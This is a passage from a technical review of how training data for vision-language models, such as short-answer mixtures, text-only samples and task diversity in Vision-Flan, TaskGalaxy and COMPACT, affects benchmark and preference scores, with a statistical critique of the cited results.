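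| The letter of an option | A-OKVQA | 66,000 | 10% |
| A short description of a region, or its coordinates | RefCOCO, Visual Genome | 134,000 | 20% |
| A one-sentence caption | TextCaps | 22,000 | 3% |
| A conversation, description or explanation by GPT-4 | LLaVA-Instruct | 158,000 | 24% |
| A text-only chat | ShareGPT | 40,000 | 6% |

Nearly half of the samples call for a word, a phrase or a letter. Among the samples with an image, three in four call for a sentence at most. Liu and colleagues merged all the academic questions about one image into a single sample, so there are more short answers than short-answer samples. They also repeated each A-OKVQA question once per answer option to make up for a shortage of multiple-choice data. The proportions in LLaVA-Next-778K may differ, but its share of text-only samples is similar, at about 5%.

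The long answers about images also have little variety. In the LLaVA-1.5 mixture, they all come from LLaVA-Instruct, which one teacher model generated using three types of prompt.

### How short reference answers become short replies

Even in this mixture, long answers make up most of the tokens. If a short answer takes 3 tokens, including its end marker, and a long one takes 150, then three short answers for every long one supply only 9 of every 159 tokens, or about 6%. The model is therefore trained mostly on continuing long answers.

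The length of a reply, however, depends mainly on the first token and on whether the model stops after the first word or phrase. Each training answer counts once at each of these two points, whatever its length. Short answers therefore outnumber long ones there by three to one, and a model can learn to write decent paragraphs but still rarely produce them.

The sentences specifying answer format in LLaVA-1.5's data limit this effect. In an example from Liu and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5 answers "Yellow" when the user asks for a single word, and later in the same conversation writes a full paragraph on why it is unusual to iron clothes on the back of a moving car. But the GPT-4 samples are the model's only training examples of paragraphs about images, so its long answers tend to resemble each other.

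Developers of other models had more trouble with overly short answers. *Cambrian-1* (2024) describes an "answer machine phenomenon", in which a model excels at visual question answering benchmarks but gives curt replies in conversation. Its developers suspected the cause was too many short-answer questions in the training data. When they added system prompts (general instructions placed before the conversation) to the training data, the model wrote longer, more engaging replies and its benchmark scores stayed the same. They illustrate the improvement with sample conversations, which are weaker evidence than a preference test. Still, the fix was easy, which suggests that the short answers had changed the model's default format but left its ability to write longer answers largely intact.

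The shift is easiest to see when a model trains on one dataset at a time. In *Continual Instruction Tuning for Large Multimodal Models* (2023), a model trained on Flickr30k captions, then on TextCaps, whose captions mention any writing in the picture, and then on VQA-v2. After TextCaps, it tended to describe words on objects that had none. After VQA-v2, its descriptions were shorter but still roughly correct. The researchers suspected that the model was fitting only the latest dataset because it had never trained on many tasks together. A mixed dataset should produce a milder version of the same effect.

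The TextCaps result also shows that a model can learn the typical content of its training answers as well as their length. The first LLaVA had a similar problem, even though its data consisted of long answers. Liu and colleagues report that it tended to answer "yes" to yes/no questions, which they attribute to the lack of such questions in its training data.

### The drop in text-only preference scores

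Instruction tuning usually updates the whole language model, so habits learned from images can also affect its answers to text-only requests. Zhao and colleagues tested several language models and the vision-language models built on them with open-ended, text-only requests. In two of the tests, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, the score is a win rate, which measures how often a judge model prefers the tested model's answer to GPT-4's.

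| Language model | Vision-language model | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2.5-7B | InternVL2-8B | 27.58 → 3.35 | 27.06 → 4.65 |
| InternLM2.5-7B | LLaVA-InternLM | 27.58 → 4.22 | 27.06 → 4.93 |
| Qwen2-7B | Qwen2-VL-7B | 24.47 → 3.85 | 32.84 → 6.46 |
| LLaMA3-8B | MiniCPM-V 2.5 | 30.19 → 7.33 | 31.96 → 8.05 |
| InternLM2-20B | InternVL2-26B | 43.35 → 5.34 | 33.75 → 11.25 |
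| Hermes2-Llama3-70B | InternVL2-76B | 46.09 → 8.32 | 57.40 → 16.17 |

Every vision-language model scores far below its language model. The relative drops are 67% to 88% on tests that report a win rate, but only 18% to 36% on AlignBench, a Chinese test that reports an average grade.

The percentages depend heavily on the opponent. In a separate test, Zhao and colleagues compared InternLM2.5-7B with a LLaVA-NeXT model built on it, using two different opponents on AlpacaEval. Against GPT-4 the win rate fell from 26.2% to 3.8%, a relative drop of 85%. Against the weaker GPT-3.5 it fell from 78.3% to 29.8%, a drop of 62%. The Bradley-Terry model gives a measure that depends less on the opponent. If $p_L$ and $p_V$ are the win rates of the language model and the vision-language model against the same opponent, then

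$$P(L \text{ beats } V) = \sigma\left(\ln\frac{p_L}{1-p_L} - \ln\frac{p_V}{1-p_V}\right)$$

The result is about 90% with either opponent, so we would expect the judge to prefer the original language model nine times out of ten in a direct contest on these requests.

That is a large loss, but it may partly reflect answer length, because a judge that favors long answers will give a terser model lower scores even if the model has lost no knowledge. Zhao and colleagues cite a version of AlpacaEval that corrects for length, but they do not specify whether their win rates include the correction.

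Most of the pairs are also imperfect comparisons. InternVL2 and Qwen2-VL were trained partly on proprietary data, and their developers may have changed the text samples, the number of training stages or the preference training when they added images. The same caution applies to MiniCPM-V 2.5. These pairs show that finished vision-language models of that period wrote less popular answers than the language models they were built on, but not that simple image questions were the cause.

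LLaVA-InternLM is a closer comparison because Zhao and colleagues trained it themselves on LLaVA-Next-778K. They froze the language model during the captioning stage, so only the 778,000 instruction samples could change how it writes. However, they name the starting model only as "InternLM-2.5-7B", which could be the raw pretrained model or the version tuned for chat. If they started from the raw model, part of the gap reflects chat training that LLaVA-InternLM never received, rather than forgetting.

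The paper also reports two different Arena-Hard scores for InternLM2.5-7B, 27.06 in one table and 19.1 in another. With the lower score, LLaVA-InternLM's relative drop would be 74% instead of 82%, which is still large.

Models with similarly poor text scores can perform very differently on images. LLaVA-InternLM and InternVL2-8B are both built on InternLM2.5-7B and do about equally badly on the text tests, yet LLaVA-InternLM wins 3.6% of comparisons on MM-AlignBench and InternVL2-8B wins 31.3%. Qwen2-VL-7B lost about as much on text as either of them and wins 44.4%. A weakened ability to chat in text therefore cannot fully explain why people or judges dislike a model's answers about images.

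### Replacing the text samples

Zhao and colleagues offer two explanations for the drop. The text-only samples in the mixture may be too few or too poor to preserve the language model's skills. Or the image samples may be so simple that the model learns to give simple answers to every prompt.

They tested the first explanation by replacing the ShareGPT conversations in LLaVA-Next-778K with newer text data. One replacement was 40,000 samples from Magpie, a set generated with the chat-tuned language model Llama 3.3. The other two were 40,000 and 80,000 samples from Condor, another synthetic set. They kept the same 738,000 image samples and the same model, a LLaVA architecture with InternLM2.5-7B. The AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard scores here are win rates against GPT-3.5.

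| Text data | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | WildVision-Bench, win rate / reward | MM-Vet | OCRBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT, 40,000 | 31.7 | 21.6 | 18.4 / −55.1 | 41.2 | 39.7 |
| Magpie, 40,000 | 65.5 | 44.6 | 16.8 / −58.9 | 37.7 | 38.7 |
| Condor, 40,000 | 72.9 | 55.7 | 16.8 / −57.4 | 38.3 | 38.5 |
| Condor, 80,000 | 75.2 | 55.7 | 16.8 / −57.0 | 38.3 | 37.6 |

The effect on text scores is large. InternLM2.5-7B itself wins 78.3% on AlpacaEval and 47.5% on Arena-Hard against GPT-3.5. A model trained with Condor comes close to the first score and exceeds the second. About 5% of the mixture was enough for this. The first explanation therefore accounts well for the loss on text, at least in English. On the Chinese AlignBench, Condor raised the score from 4.7 to 5.6 or 5.7, but Magpie lowered it to 4.5.

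None of this carried over to requests with images. A plausible reason is that the answers for all the inputs with an image were unchanged. The model could therefore learn to write like Condor when there was no image and keep writing like the academic question sets when there was one.

### Harm or merely no benefit

Zhao and colleagues' results support a weaker claim than their conclusion that better text data made the model worse at image tasks. On WildVision-Bench, which has 500 questions, the fall from 18.4% to 16.8% amounts to eight questions. The standard error of the difference is about 2.4 points, so a fall of 1.6 points could easily be chance. The reward fell by 1.9 to 3.8 points, with a standard error of about 3.3 if the verdicts are distributed as they are for MiniCPM-V 2.5, which has a similar reward on MM-AlignBench.

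The fall on MM-Vet is larger, at 2.9 to 3.5 points, but the test has only 218 questions, so the standard error of a difference is up to 4.7 points. The true error on both tests is probably smaller because the models answer the same questions, though not small enough to make these falls convincing.

Zhao and colleagues report two WildVision-Bench win rates for the same baseline, and the gap between them is larger than the supposed harm. LLaVA-NeXT with InternLM2.5-7B, trained on LLaVA-Next-778K, scores 23.4% in one table and 30.4% in another, and they do not explain why. The discrepancy also affects their other results, since the 6.2-point gain from their own image data becomes a 0.8-point loss against the higher figure.

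The best argument for real harm is that all three new models scored below the baseline on all five image tests, including two more that Zhao and colleagues ran, MMBench and AI2D, a test on diagrams. However, all 15 comparisons use the same baseline run, which weakens this evidence. If that run happened to turn out well, all 15 differences would be negative even if the text data had no effect.

If Condor were harmful, doubling it from 40,000 to 80,000 samples should also have lowered scores. The WildVision-Bench win rate, MM-Vet and MMBench did not change, and AI2D rose from 73.6 to 74.0. Only OCRBench, which tests reading text in images, fell further. Condor may still do a small amount of harm, perhaps to reading text in particular, but establishing this would take several training runs per mixture.

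It is much clearer that the change of data did not substantially improve answers about images. A 95% interval for its effect on WildVision-Bench runs from a loss of about 6 points to a gain of about 3, while the same change raised the AlpacaEval score by more than 30 points. Even a gain at the top of that interval would be a small fraction of the gain on text.

### Better image data and text scores

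Transfer in the opposite direction worked better. Zhao and colleagues replaced all the text-only samples in the mixture with their OmniAlign-V data, which consists mostly of open-ended questions about images, and repeated the text tests. The win rates are again measured against GPT-3.5.

| Model | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT with InternLM2.5-7B, LLaVA-Next-778K | 29.8 | 21.4 |
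| The same with OmniAlign-V and no text samples | 50.1 | 30.4 |
| InternLM2.5-7B alone | 78.3 | 47.5 |
| LLaVA-NeXT with Qwen2.5-32B, LLaVA-Next-778K | 50.6 | 54.5 |
| The same with OmniAlign-V and no text samples | 77.6 | 87.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B alone | 92.1 | 94.8 |

For the smaller model, the new image data closed about 40% of the gap to the language model on AlpacaEval and a third of it on Arena-Hard. For the larger model, it closed about 65% and 80%, respectively. These gains are too large to be sampling error, and they support the second explanation. Training a model to give fuller answers about images also makes its answers to text fuller, even without text-only samples.

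The model may have done better on text tests by imitating the style of the training answers, so the result does not show that the images taught it anything about language. GPT-4o wrote most of the answers in OmniAlign-V, and the prompt for its knowledge questions specified comprehensive answers with headings and lists. Judge models tend to score such answers highly. Training on the same text without the images might have helped as much or more. Condor's 40,000 text samples raised AlpacaEval scores more than OmniAlign-V did, though in a slightly different architecture.

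The two experiments differ too much to show that alignment transfers from images to text but not from text to images. The new text data made up 5% to 10% of its mixture, and its effect had to outweigh that of 738,000 unchanged image samples, most of which probably had short answers. OmniAlign-V contributed 205,000 samples, over a fifth of its mixture, and no text-only samples remained to counteract their effect. A fair test would add equal numbers of answers from the same teacher, once with images and once without, to a mixture that was otherwise the same.

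### Language skills that survive

*Training-Free Mitigation of Language Reasoning Degradation After Multimodal Instruction Tuning* (Ratzlaff, Luo and colleagues, 2024) shows that arithmetic alone, without further training, can recover much of the language skill a model loses during visual instruction tuning. This suggests that the tuning does not destroy the skill. The paper first compares three LLaVA models with the language models they were built on, using eight text-only reasoning tasks. The one built on Mistral, an open language model, did worse than Mistral on every task except CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. The two built on Vicuna matched or beat Vicuna on most tasks.

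To repair the Mistral version, they moved its weights part of the way back towards those of the original language model, a technique known as model merging. With $\theta_{\text{llm}}$ for the original weights and $\theta_{\text{vlm}}$ for the weights of the same network after visual tuning, the procedure is

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{vlm}} + \alpha \cdot \text{top}_K\left(\theta_{\text{llm}} - \theta_{\text{vlm}}\right)$$

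The function $\text{top}_K$ keeps only the largest differences and sets the rest to zero, on the theory that the weights that moved most are those where tuning damaged language skills. The factor $\alpha$ determines how far to go back. (The paper prints the subtraction the other way round, which would push the weights further from the original, contrary to its own description.)

With $\alpha$ at about 0.1, the merged model recovered most of its lost accuracy on the language tasks. It also improved on three of five vision tasks, perhaps because those tasks need language skills too. Larger values brought the language scores closer to Mistral's but lowered the vision scores. *Locate-then-Merge* (2025) reports that restoring all the original weights of Llama 3 or Mistral sharply reduced the vision-language model's accuracy on image tasks, so a useful merge has to be partial or selective.

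Merging is such a small step that its success suggests the skills were still mostly present in the weights. Similarly, in *Cambrian-1*, changing the prompts was enough to bring back longer replies. However, Ratzlaff and colleagues measured accuracy on reasoning tasks, not whether people preferred the merged model's answers. Merging might also restore the original model's writing style, but this would need to be tested, for example on WildVision-Bench.

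### Whether the language model matters more than the data

Ratzlaff and colleagues also conclude that the choice of language model matters more than the choice of instruction data. LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-1.6 had similar results when both were built on Vicuna, even though their training data differed. The Mistral version of LLaVA-1.6 had a much larger loss than the Vicuna version, even though both were trained on the same data. Mistral was the stronger language model to begin with, so they suggest that stronger models have more to lose.

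This is a useful warning against blaming the data alone, but it rests on two language models and two closely related datasets. LLaVA-1.6's data is a revised version of LLaVA-1.5's, so comparing them could hardly show the effect of a very different mixture. Zhao and colleagues kept the language model fixed, changed the data much more, and saw large differences. They also measured a different outcome, since a model that chooses the right option in a reasoning test can still write answers that people dislike.

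The losses varied by task as well. All three models did much worse than their language models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, but better on CommonsenseQA. Ratzlaff and colleagues examined 20 questions per model that the vision-language model answered correctly and its language model did not. For 60% of them, a picture could convey the relevant knowledge, such as where cars usually travel at very high speeds. The researchers suggest that visual training helps with questions of this kind and hurts performance on tasks unrelated to vision, such as maths.

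Short answers in the training data could also contribute to the drop on GSM8K, though Ratzlaff and colleagues did not test this. Language models solve maths problems more reliably when they write out the steps, and a model trained on one-word answers may skip them. In *Cambrian-1*, system prompts that encouraged the model to reason before answering improved its maths results, which is consistent with this explanation.

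A language model's earlier training may matter more than its strength. In *Improving Multimodal Large Language Models Using Continual Learning* (2024), instruction-tuned versions of LLaMA 2 and the small model Pythia lost little or no accuracy on text tasks after LLaVA-style training, and sometimes improved. The versions without instruction tuning varied more, and that version of Pythia forgot more. The researchers attribute this to the similarity between text and visual instructions, which leaves less for the second round of tuning to overwrite. These results again concern accuracy, and the combined evidence from these papers roughly suggests that a chat-tuned model could keep its accuracy but still lose its conversational style.

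### Evidence that text training can help with images

Developers often mix text-only samples into the training data to protect language skills. *Wings* (2024) lists this replay of text data among the existing remedies for what it calls "text-only forgetting". LLaVA-1.5's language model, Vicuna, had already trained on ShareGPT conversations, so when Liu and colleagues added 40,000 of them to the mixture, it was almost literally replay.

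After adding the ShareGPT conversations, Liu and colleagues observed longer and more detailed answers about images, although the MM-Vet score rose only from 30.7 to 31.1, well within the noise. The model also learned to answer in the user's language. All of its image instructions were in English, but it scored 63.6 on the Chinese version of MMBench, while Qwen-VL-Chat, which had trained on Chinese image instructions, scored 56.7. Liu and colleagues partly attribute this to the multilingual chats in ShareGPT.

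Their comparison of language models supports this. Vicuna-1.5 and LLaMA-2-Chat both derive from LLaMA 2, and the vision-language models built on them scored almost the same on the English MMBench. The model built on LLaMA-2-Chat did worse on the Chinese version, which Liu and colleagues attribute partly to its mostly English text tuning. So some habits learned from text, such as which language to answer in, carry over to images. The image data didn't override these habits here, because no image sample taught the model to answer a Chinese question in English.

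*MLAN* (2024) goes further and uses text as the main source of instruction data. Its developers first taught a pretrained model to follow many kinds of text-only instructions, then added a relatively small number of image examples. They argue that the ability to follow instructions carries over to images with little visual supervision. This is hard to reconcile with a general claim that text alignment does not transfer, but it is compatible with Zhao and colleagues' numbers. Their mixture added a little text to many image questions. *MLAN* uses more text than image data, so there is less image data to override what the model learned from text.

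The clearest measurements come from reward models, which judge answers instead of writing them. Wang and colleagues trained theirs, MSRL, in three stages, first on text preferences, then on preference data with captions in place of pictures, and finally on preference data with pictures. They also trained versions with one stage left out and tested them on VL-RewardBench.

| Training | General requests | Hallucination | Reasoning | Average |
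|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image preference data only | 57.2 | 74.5 | 68.2 | 66.6 |
| All stages | 75.4 | 78.2 | 74.2 | 75.9 |
| Without the text stage | 62.7 | 73.4 | 70.2 | 68.8 |
| Without the final image stage | 70.8 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 72.6 |

Removing the text stage lowered the average score by 7.1 points and the score on general requests, where preference matters most, by 12.7. The drop on general requests is about two and a half standard errors, given 183 pairs. The version without the final image stage still beat the one trained only on image preferences by 6 points, but that version had learned from captions and image-based reasoning in the middle stage. The ablation is flawed because removing the text stage also removed a preliminary round of training on 40,000 written explanations of preferences.

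A preference for clear, complete and relevant answers thus seems to carry over from text to images when the model's task is to recognise such answers. A reward model compares two finished answers, but a model that writes answers has to overcome a tendency to stop after a few words. Wang and colleagues' later training stages also reinforced what the text stage had taught, whereas the image samples in Zhao and colleagues' mixture worked against the new text data.

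### Newer open models

Two reports from the Qwen developers suggest that the large text gap came from the training recipes used at the time. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) compares its largest vision-language model with a text-only Qwen3 model of the same size. The *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) does the same for the reasoning version of a smaller model that also handles audio and video.

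| Test | Qwen3-VL-235B | Text-only Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-Omni-30B | Text-only Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard v2 | 77.4 | 79.2 | 55.1 | 56.0 |
| Creative Writing v3 | 86.5 | 87.5 | 82.5 | 84.4 |
| WritingBench | 85.5 | 85.2 | 85.5 | 85.0 |
| IFEval | 87.8 | 88.7 | 85.1 | 88.9 |

Qwen3-VL trails its text-only counterpart by 2% in relative terms on Arena-Hard v2, whereas Qwen2-VL-7B trailed its counterpart by 80% on the original Arena-Hard. The largest remaining gap is Qwen3-Omni's 3.8 points on IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys checkable instructions such as a word limit. The models in each pair have separate training histories, so these comparisons are as loose as most of those in Zhao and colleagues' table. They still show that a model can handle images without a large loss on text.

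Qwen3-VL also does well on open-ended requests about images. In the Qwen team's own comparison on MM-MT-Bench, where a judge model grades conversations about images, its non-reasoning version scored 8.5, against 7.9 for Claude Opus 4.1 without reasoning and 7.5 for GPT-5 at its lowest reasoning setting.

The training recipes of *Qwen3-VL* and LLaVA-NeXT differ in their use of reinforcement learning as well as in their image questions. After instruction tuning, Qwen3-VL's developers used reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and learns from the scores they receive. One part of this stage rewards answers to open-ended requests for helpfulness, accuracy and style, and another rewards following instructions on content, length and format. The developers also targeted faults left over from instruction tuning, such as repetition and formatting errors, with a dataset of prompts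 known to provoke them. They did not publish a version of the model without these steps, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the steps and how much from better instruction data.

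## The range of tasks in the dataset

Training on many more kinds of task is one possible remedy for data dominated by simple recognition questions. *Vision-Flan* (Xu, Feng and colleagues, 2024) assembled 187 tasks from academic datasets. The resulting model scored 69.8 on MMBench, compared with 66.7 for LLaVA-1.5. But on LLaVA-Bench, where a judge model grades answers to open-ended requests, it scored only 38.5, compared with 70.7 for LLaVA-1.5.

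### What counts as one task

Task diversity is the number and spread of distinct kinds of task in a dataset. The number depends on how researchers separate one task from another. According to counts that Xu and colleagues collected from the original papers, the dataset for the first LLaVA model has 3 tasks, M3IT has 40 and MultiInstruct has 62. But LLaVA's conversations count as a single task, even though they can include questions about colour, number and position, which are separate tasks in Vision-Flan.

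Some of Vision-Flan's tasks differ only slightly from one another. Seven use iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs, and most of these involve naming the organism at a different taxonomic level, such as family, order or phylum. Ten use PACS, a set of pictures in several artistic styles. Three of the ten involve identifying the object in a painting, cartoon or photograph, and the other seven involve identifying the picture's style, with separate tasks for dogs, elephants, giraffes, guitars, horses, houses and people. Four more are the same dialogue task with conversations of different lengths. The paper gives the total number of tasks as 187 in the text and 196 in a table. Merging the 21 tasks described here into four would reduce the total from 187 to 170 without changing any training examples.

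Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report 19,227 task types in *TaskGalaxy*. They wrote a few by hand and had GPT-4o extend them into a tree, with 115 types at the top level, 2,796 at the second and 14,370 at the third. For example, reading text is a top-level type, and reading text on web pages is one of its branches. The same data could therefore count as 115 tasks or more than 19,000. Each type has about 22 samples on average, compared with 8,900 per task in Vision-Flan.

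Tasks can differ in the skill they need or in what the picture shows. For example, judging the style of a dog picture takes the same skill as judging the style of an elephant picture. *Concepts or Skills?* (2025) examines whether a benchmark benefits more from training data with similar skills or similar visual concepts. Its targeted data selection improved results by an average of 0.9% over the best untargeted method, so the distinction had a small effect at most.

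Researchers can also measure variety without naming any tasks. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-DPO*, use an embedding model to convert each sample's input into a vector $e_i$. The diversity that sample $i$ adds to a set $S$ of samples already chosen is

$$d_i(S) = 1 - \max_{j \in S} \max\left(0, \cos(e_i, e_j)\right)$$

A near-copy of a chosen sample adds almost nothing, and a sample unlike all the others adds close to 1. This avoids arbitrary task boundaries, but the result depends on which inputs the embedding model places close together.

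### How Xu and colleagues built Vision-Flan

Two senior doctoral students searched for high-quality datasets and divided them among seven annotators, all graduate students in computer science. They had chosen these annotators from 21 candidates. Each candidate had three days to process three datasets and write instructions for them, then two days to revise the work after feedback.

The annotators converted every dataset to a common format, with an image, an instruction, a target answer and sometimes extra text. Many tasks came directly from the datasets, and the team made others by combining or simplifying existing labels. For example, each image in the Concadia dataset has a caption and a snippet of background knowledge, so the team created a task whose answer includes both. They used the object labels in MSCOCO to make a task of choosing which of several listed objects is in the picture.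 The team solved 20 examples of each new task by hand and accepted the task only if their answers matched the targets.

Annotators wrote the instructions, and one of two researchers sent each instruction back for revision until it was clear and a person could follow it. The two researchers then selected the final tasks, leaving out any that overlapped with others. They sampled up to 10,000 examples per task, for a total of 1,664,261.

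The answers mostly kept the short form they had in the source datasets, despite the care that went into the choice of tasks, the instructions and the checks. One instruction explains at some length what an aircraft manufacturer is, and the target answer is "British Aerospace". The target for a visual puzzle is "Option 6", and for a question about a medical scan it is "Yes". Even the tasks that call for written text usually have targets of one or two sentences. About half of the 187 tasks are classification, based on the categories in the paper's appendix.

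### Ten tasks against 187

Xu and colleagues trained the same model on a fixed number of examples, drawn from either a few tasks or all of them, to separate the effect of the number of tasks from that of the amount of data. They used LLaVA-1.5's architecture with a 13-billion-parameter Vicuna, starting from a checkpoint that had completed the captioning stage but not instruction tuning. The first row shows that checkpoint's scores. POPE tests whether a model reports objects that are not in the picture.

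| Training data | MMBench | MME | POPE | MMMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction tuning | 45.0 | 936.3 | 51.9 | not reported |
| 100,000 examples, 10 tasks | 58.3 | 723.9 | 81.0 | 32.6 |
| 100,000 examples, 187 tasks | 58.8 | 1314.3 | 83.3 | 33.3 |
| 200,000 examples, 20 tasks | 58.8 | 897.3 | 83.4 | 31.8 |
| 200,000 examples, 187 tasks | 63.5 | 1373.5 | 83.6 | 33.7 |

The 187-task sets have 500 examples per task, or 93,500 in total, slightly fewer than their labels indicate. More data therefore cannot explain their higher scores.

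The effect on MME is very large. The maximum perception score is 2,000 and random guessing would score about 750, so the 10-task model did no better than chance. It also did worse than the checkpoint it started from. Poor coverage of MME's subjects is a more likely explanation than a lost ability to answer yes/no questions, because the model scored 81.0 on POPE, which also consists of them. MME includes questions about celebrities, artworks, scenes and printed text. Vision-Flan has tasks on all of these, but a set of ten tasks could easily miss most of them. If so, the 187-task model did well because its data included the kinds of question on the test, and a different choice of ten tasks might have given a very different score.

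On MMBench, the number of tasks made no real difference with 100,000 examples (0.5 points) and a moderate one with 200,000 (4.7 points). The gains on MMMU are too small to interpret from single training runs. Adding tasks also brought in images from many more datasets, so some of the benefit could come from the images rather than the tasks.

A comparison with LLaVA-1.5's own data also suggests that the number of tasks predicts capability poorly. In *DICS*, Hong, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 on a 186,000-sample version of Vision-Flan and on 166,000 random samples from the LLaVA-1.5 mixture, which has only ten sources. The table groups their twelve test scores and averages each group.

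| Tests | Vision-Flan, 186,000 samples | LLaVA-1.5 mixture, 166,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| MME and MMBench (English and Chinese) | 51.9 | 55.8 |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 42.1 | 44.0 |
| Documents and diagrams | 29.5 | 29.4 |
| Hallucination | 58.2 | 55.5 |
| MM-Vet | 35.3 | 38.1 |

The dataset with 187 tasks has no overall advantage at this size. The comparison is slightly unfair to Vision-Flan, because one sample in the LLaVA mixture can contain several questions about the same image. Still, the comparison suggests that much of the full Vision-Flan model's lead over LLaVA-1.5 on MMBench comes from training on 1.66 million samples instead of 665,000. Xu and colleagues' own model scored 63.5 with 200,000 examples from all 187 tasks, below LLaVA-1.5's 66.7.

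### High capability and low preference scores

Xu and colleagues trained a model, Vision-Flan Base, on the full dataset and compared it with two LLaVA models that use the same language model and image encoder.

| Model | MMBench | MME | MM-Vet | LLaVA-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction tuning | 45.0 | 936.3 | not reported | 32.4 |
| LLaVA | 38.7 | 1151.6 | 33.4 | 70.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 66.7 | 1531.3 | 35.4 | 70.7 |
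| Vision-Flan Base | 69.8 | 1537.8 | 33.4 | 38.5 |

Training on 187 tasks raised the MMBench score by 24.8 points but the LLaVA-Bench score by only 6.1. LLaVA, trained on instruction data written entirely by GPT-4, has the lowest MMBench score in the table and the highest LLaVA-Bench score. Training on a wide range of closed tasks, which have one short correct answer, therefore builds capability but does not teach a model to write answers that a judge prefers.

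Xu and colleagues attribute the low score to the short target answers. Results on MM-Vet support this. Its judge checks only whether an answer is correct, so a short answer can pass, and Vision-Flan Base scored just 2 points below LLaVA-1.5, well within the noise. The model could evidently answer many open questions correctly, but in a form that earned low grades on LLaVA-Bench. A second stage of tuning on only 1,000 GPT-4-written samples raised its LLaVA-Bench score to 78.3.

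Another experiment by Xu and colleagues shows that a high LLaVA-Bench score depends little on vision. They replaced the tuned language model in Vision-Flan Base with LLaMA-2-Chat, which has the same architecture but had never been trained on images. MMBench fell from 69.8 to 47.2, while LLaVA-Bench rose from 38.5 to 69.9, less than a point below LLaVA-1.5. Xu and colleagues suspect that the benchmark depends more on what the language model already knows than on understanding the picture. Human voters, who can see the image, might rate LLaMA-2-Chat's answers lower than GPT-4 does, and they might rate short correct answers higher.

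The experiment also does not show whether the number of tasks affects preference at all, because Xu and colleagues did not report LLaVA-Bench scores for the 10-task and 20-task models. Those models might have scored about the same as Vision-Flan Base, since most of their training answers were probably just as short.

### Thousands of task types

Chen and colleagues increased the number of task types in steps from 2,000 to 19,227 while keeping the amount of data at 100,000 samples. They tested each model on 15 benchmarks and MME. One of these, LLaVA-in-the-Wild, is the 60-question version of LLaVA-Bench and measures something close to preference. They report that scores on it rose consistently with the number of task types.

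This is the most direct evidence that task diversity can help align models with human preferences, but the design is flawed because the smallest and largest sets differ in how common their task types are, as well as in how many they have. No type in TaskGalaxy has more than 55 samples, so to reach 100,000 samples with 2,000 types, an average of 50 each, Chen and colleagues had to use the types with the most samples. The full set averages about five samples per type and includes many rare types. Even the smallest set has ten times as many types as Vision-Flan has tasks, so the experiment does not cover the range from a handful of tasks to a few hundred.

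The gains were small when Chen and colleagues added all 413,648 TaskGalaxy samples to LLaVA-1.5's original data.

| Model | LLaVA-in-the-Wild | Average of 15 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 53.0 → 56.3 | 44.5 → 49.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 62.6 → 63.1 | 45.2 → 49.0 |
| InternVL-Chat-v1.0-7B | 51.6 → 54.8 | 47.8 → 50.8 |
| InternVL-Chat-v1.0-13B | 51.7 → 52.9 | 49.9 → 53.5 |

All four LLaVA-in-the-Wild scores went up, by 2 points on average, which makes chance an unlikely explanation. But the training sets were also 62% larger. GPT-4o both wrote the new questions and answers and judged the test, so its style alone could account for a gain of this size.

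The larger gains in the right-hand column also call for caution. Before training on TaskGalaxy, LLaVA-1.5-13B scored 7.5 on MMMU, but Xu and colleagues report 33.6 for the same model. Most MMMU questions are multiple choice, so 7.5 is far worse than guessing and probably means that the scoring often failed to recognise the model's answers. After training, the model scored 17.8, which is still below chance. Some of the average improvement may therefore come from answers in a format that the scoring accepts rather than from better understanding.

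### Several skills in one question

A developer can make each question require more skills instead of adding tasks. *Visual Compositional Tuning* (Wu, Hwang et al., 2025) lists ten "atomic" visual skills, including recognising colours, counting, reading text and locating objects relative to each other. It measures a question's complexity by $k$, the number of these skills the question needs. "What color is the car?" has $k = 2$, because the model must find the car and identify its colour. Asking for the colour of the object to the left of the car adds a spatial relationship and makes $k = 3$.

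Wu and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash judge how many of ten skills each of 5,400 questions from the LLaVA-1.5 mixture needed. The average was 1.95, and 77% of the questions needed two or fewer. Only 0.06% needed all ten. These were the most complex by this measure, and they included plain open-ended requests, such as one to describe a photo in detail.

Their method, COMPACT, picks one, two or three skills at random for an image and has Gemini write a question that combines them and has a concise answer. Ten skills allow 175 combinations, about as many as Vision-Flan has tasks. Gemini then checks that each question needs the chosen skills, and the method discards questions that share more than 60% of their words with earlier ones. The average complexity rises to 2.89. Wu and colleagues added 32,000 of these samples to a random 5% of the LLaVA-1.5 mixture, which preserves a range of answer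 formats, and trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 on the result.

They report that COMPACT reaches 100.2% of full-data performance with a tenth of the data. The figure is an average over $m = 8$ benchmarks:

$$\text{Rel} = \frac{100}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{s_i^{\text{subset}}}{s_i^{\text{full}}}$$

where $s_i$ is the score on benchmark $i$. An average like this can hide a loss in preference, because a large gain on one test offsets losses on others. InfoVQA, which has questions about infographics, rose by 13.8%, and without it the average would be 98.2%. LLaVA-in-the-Wild, the closest of the eight to a preference test, fell from 68.5 with the full data to 64.5, no better than the 64.3 from a random sample of the same size.

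Wu and colleagues ran a control experiment to separate the effect of complexity from the effect of changing the teacher. They had Gemini write a second dataset with the same skills and complexity as the original mixture, and trained on 49,000 samples in each case.

| Training data | Relative performance | LLaVA-in-the-Wild |
|---|---|---|
| Random part of the LLaVA-1.5 mixture | 96.3% | 70.5 |
| Gemini's questions, original complexity | 97.6% | 66.8 |
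| Gemini's questions, higher complexity | 98.8% | 66.6 |

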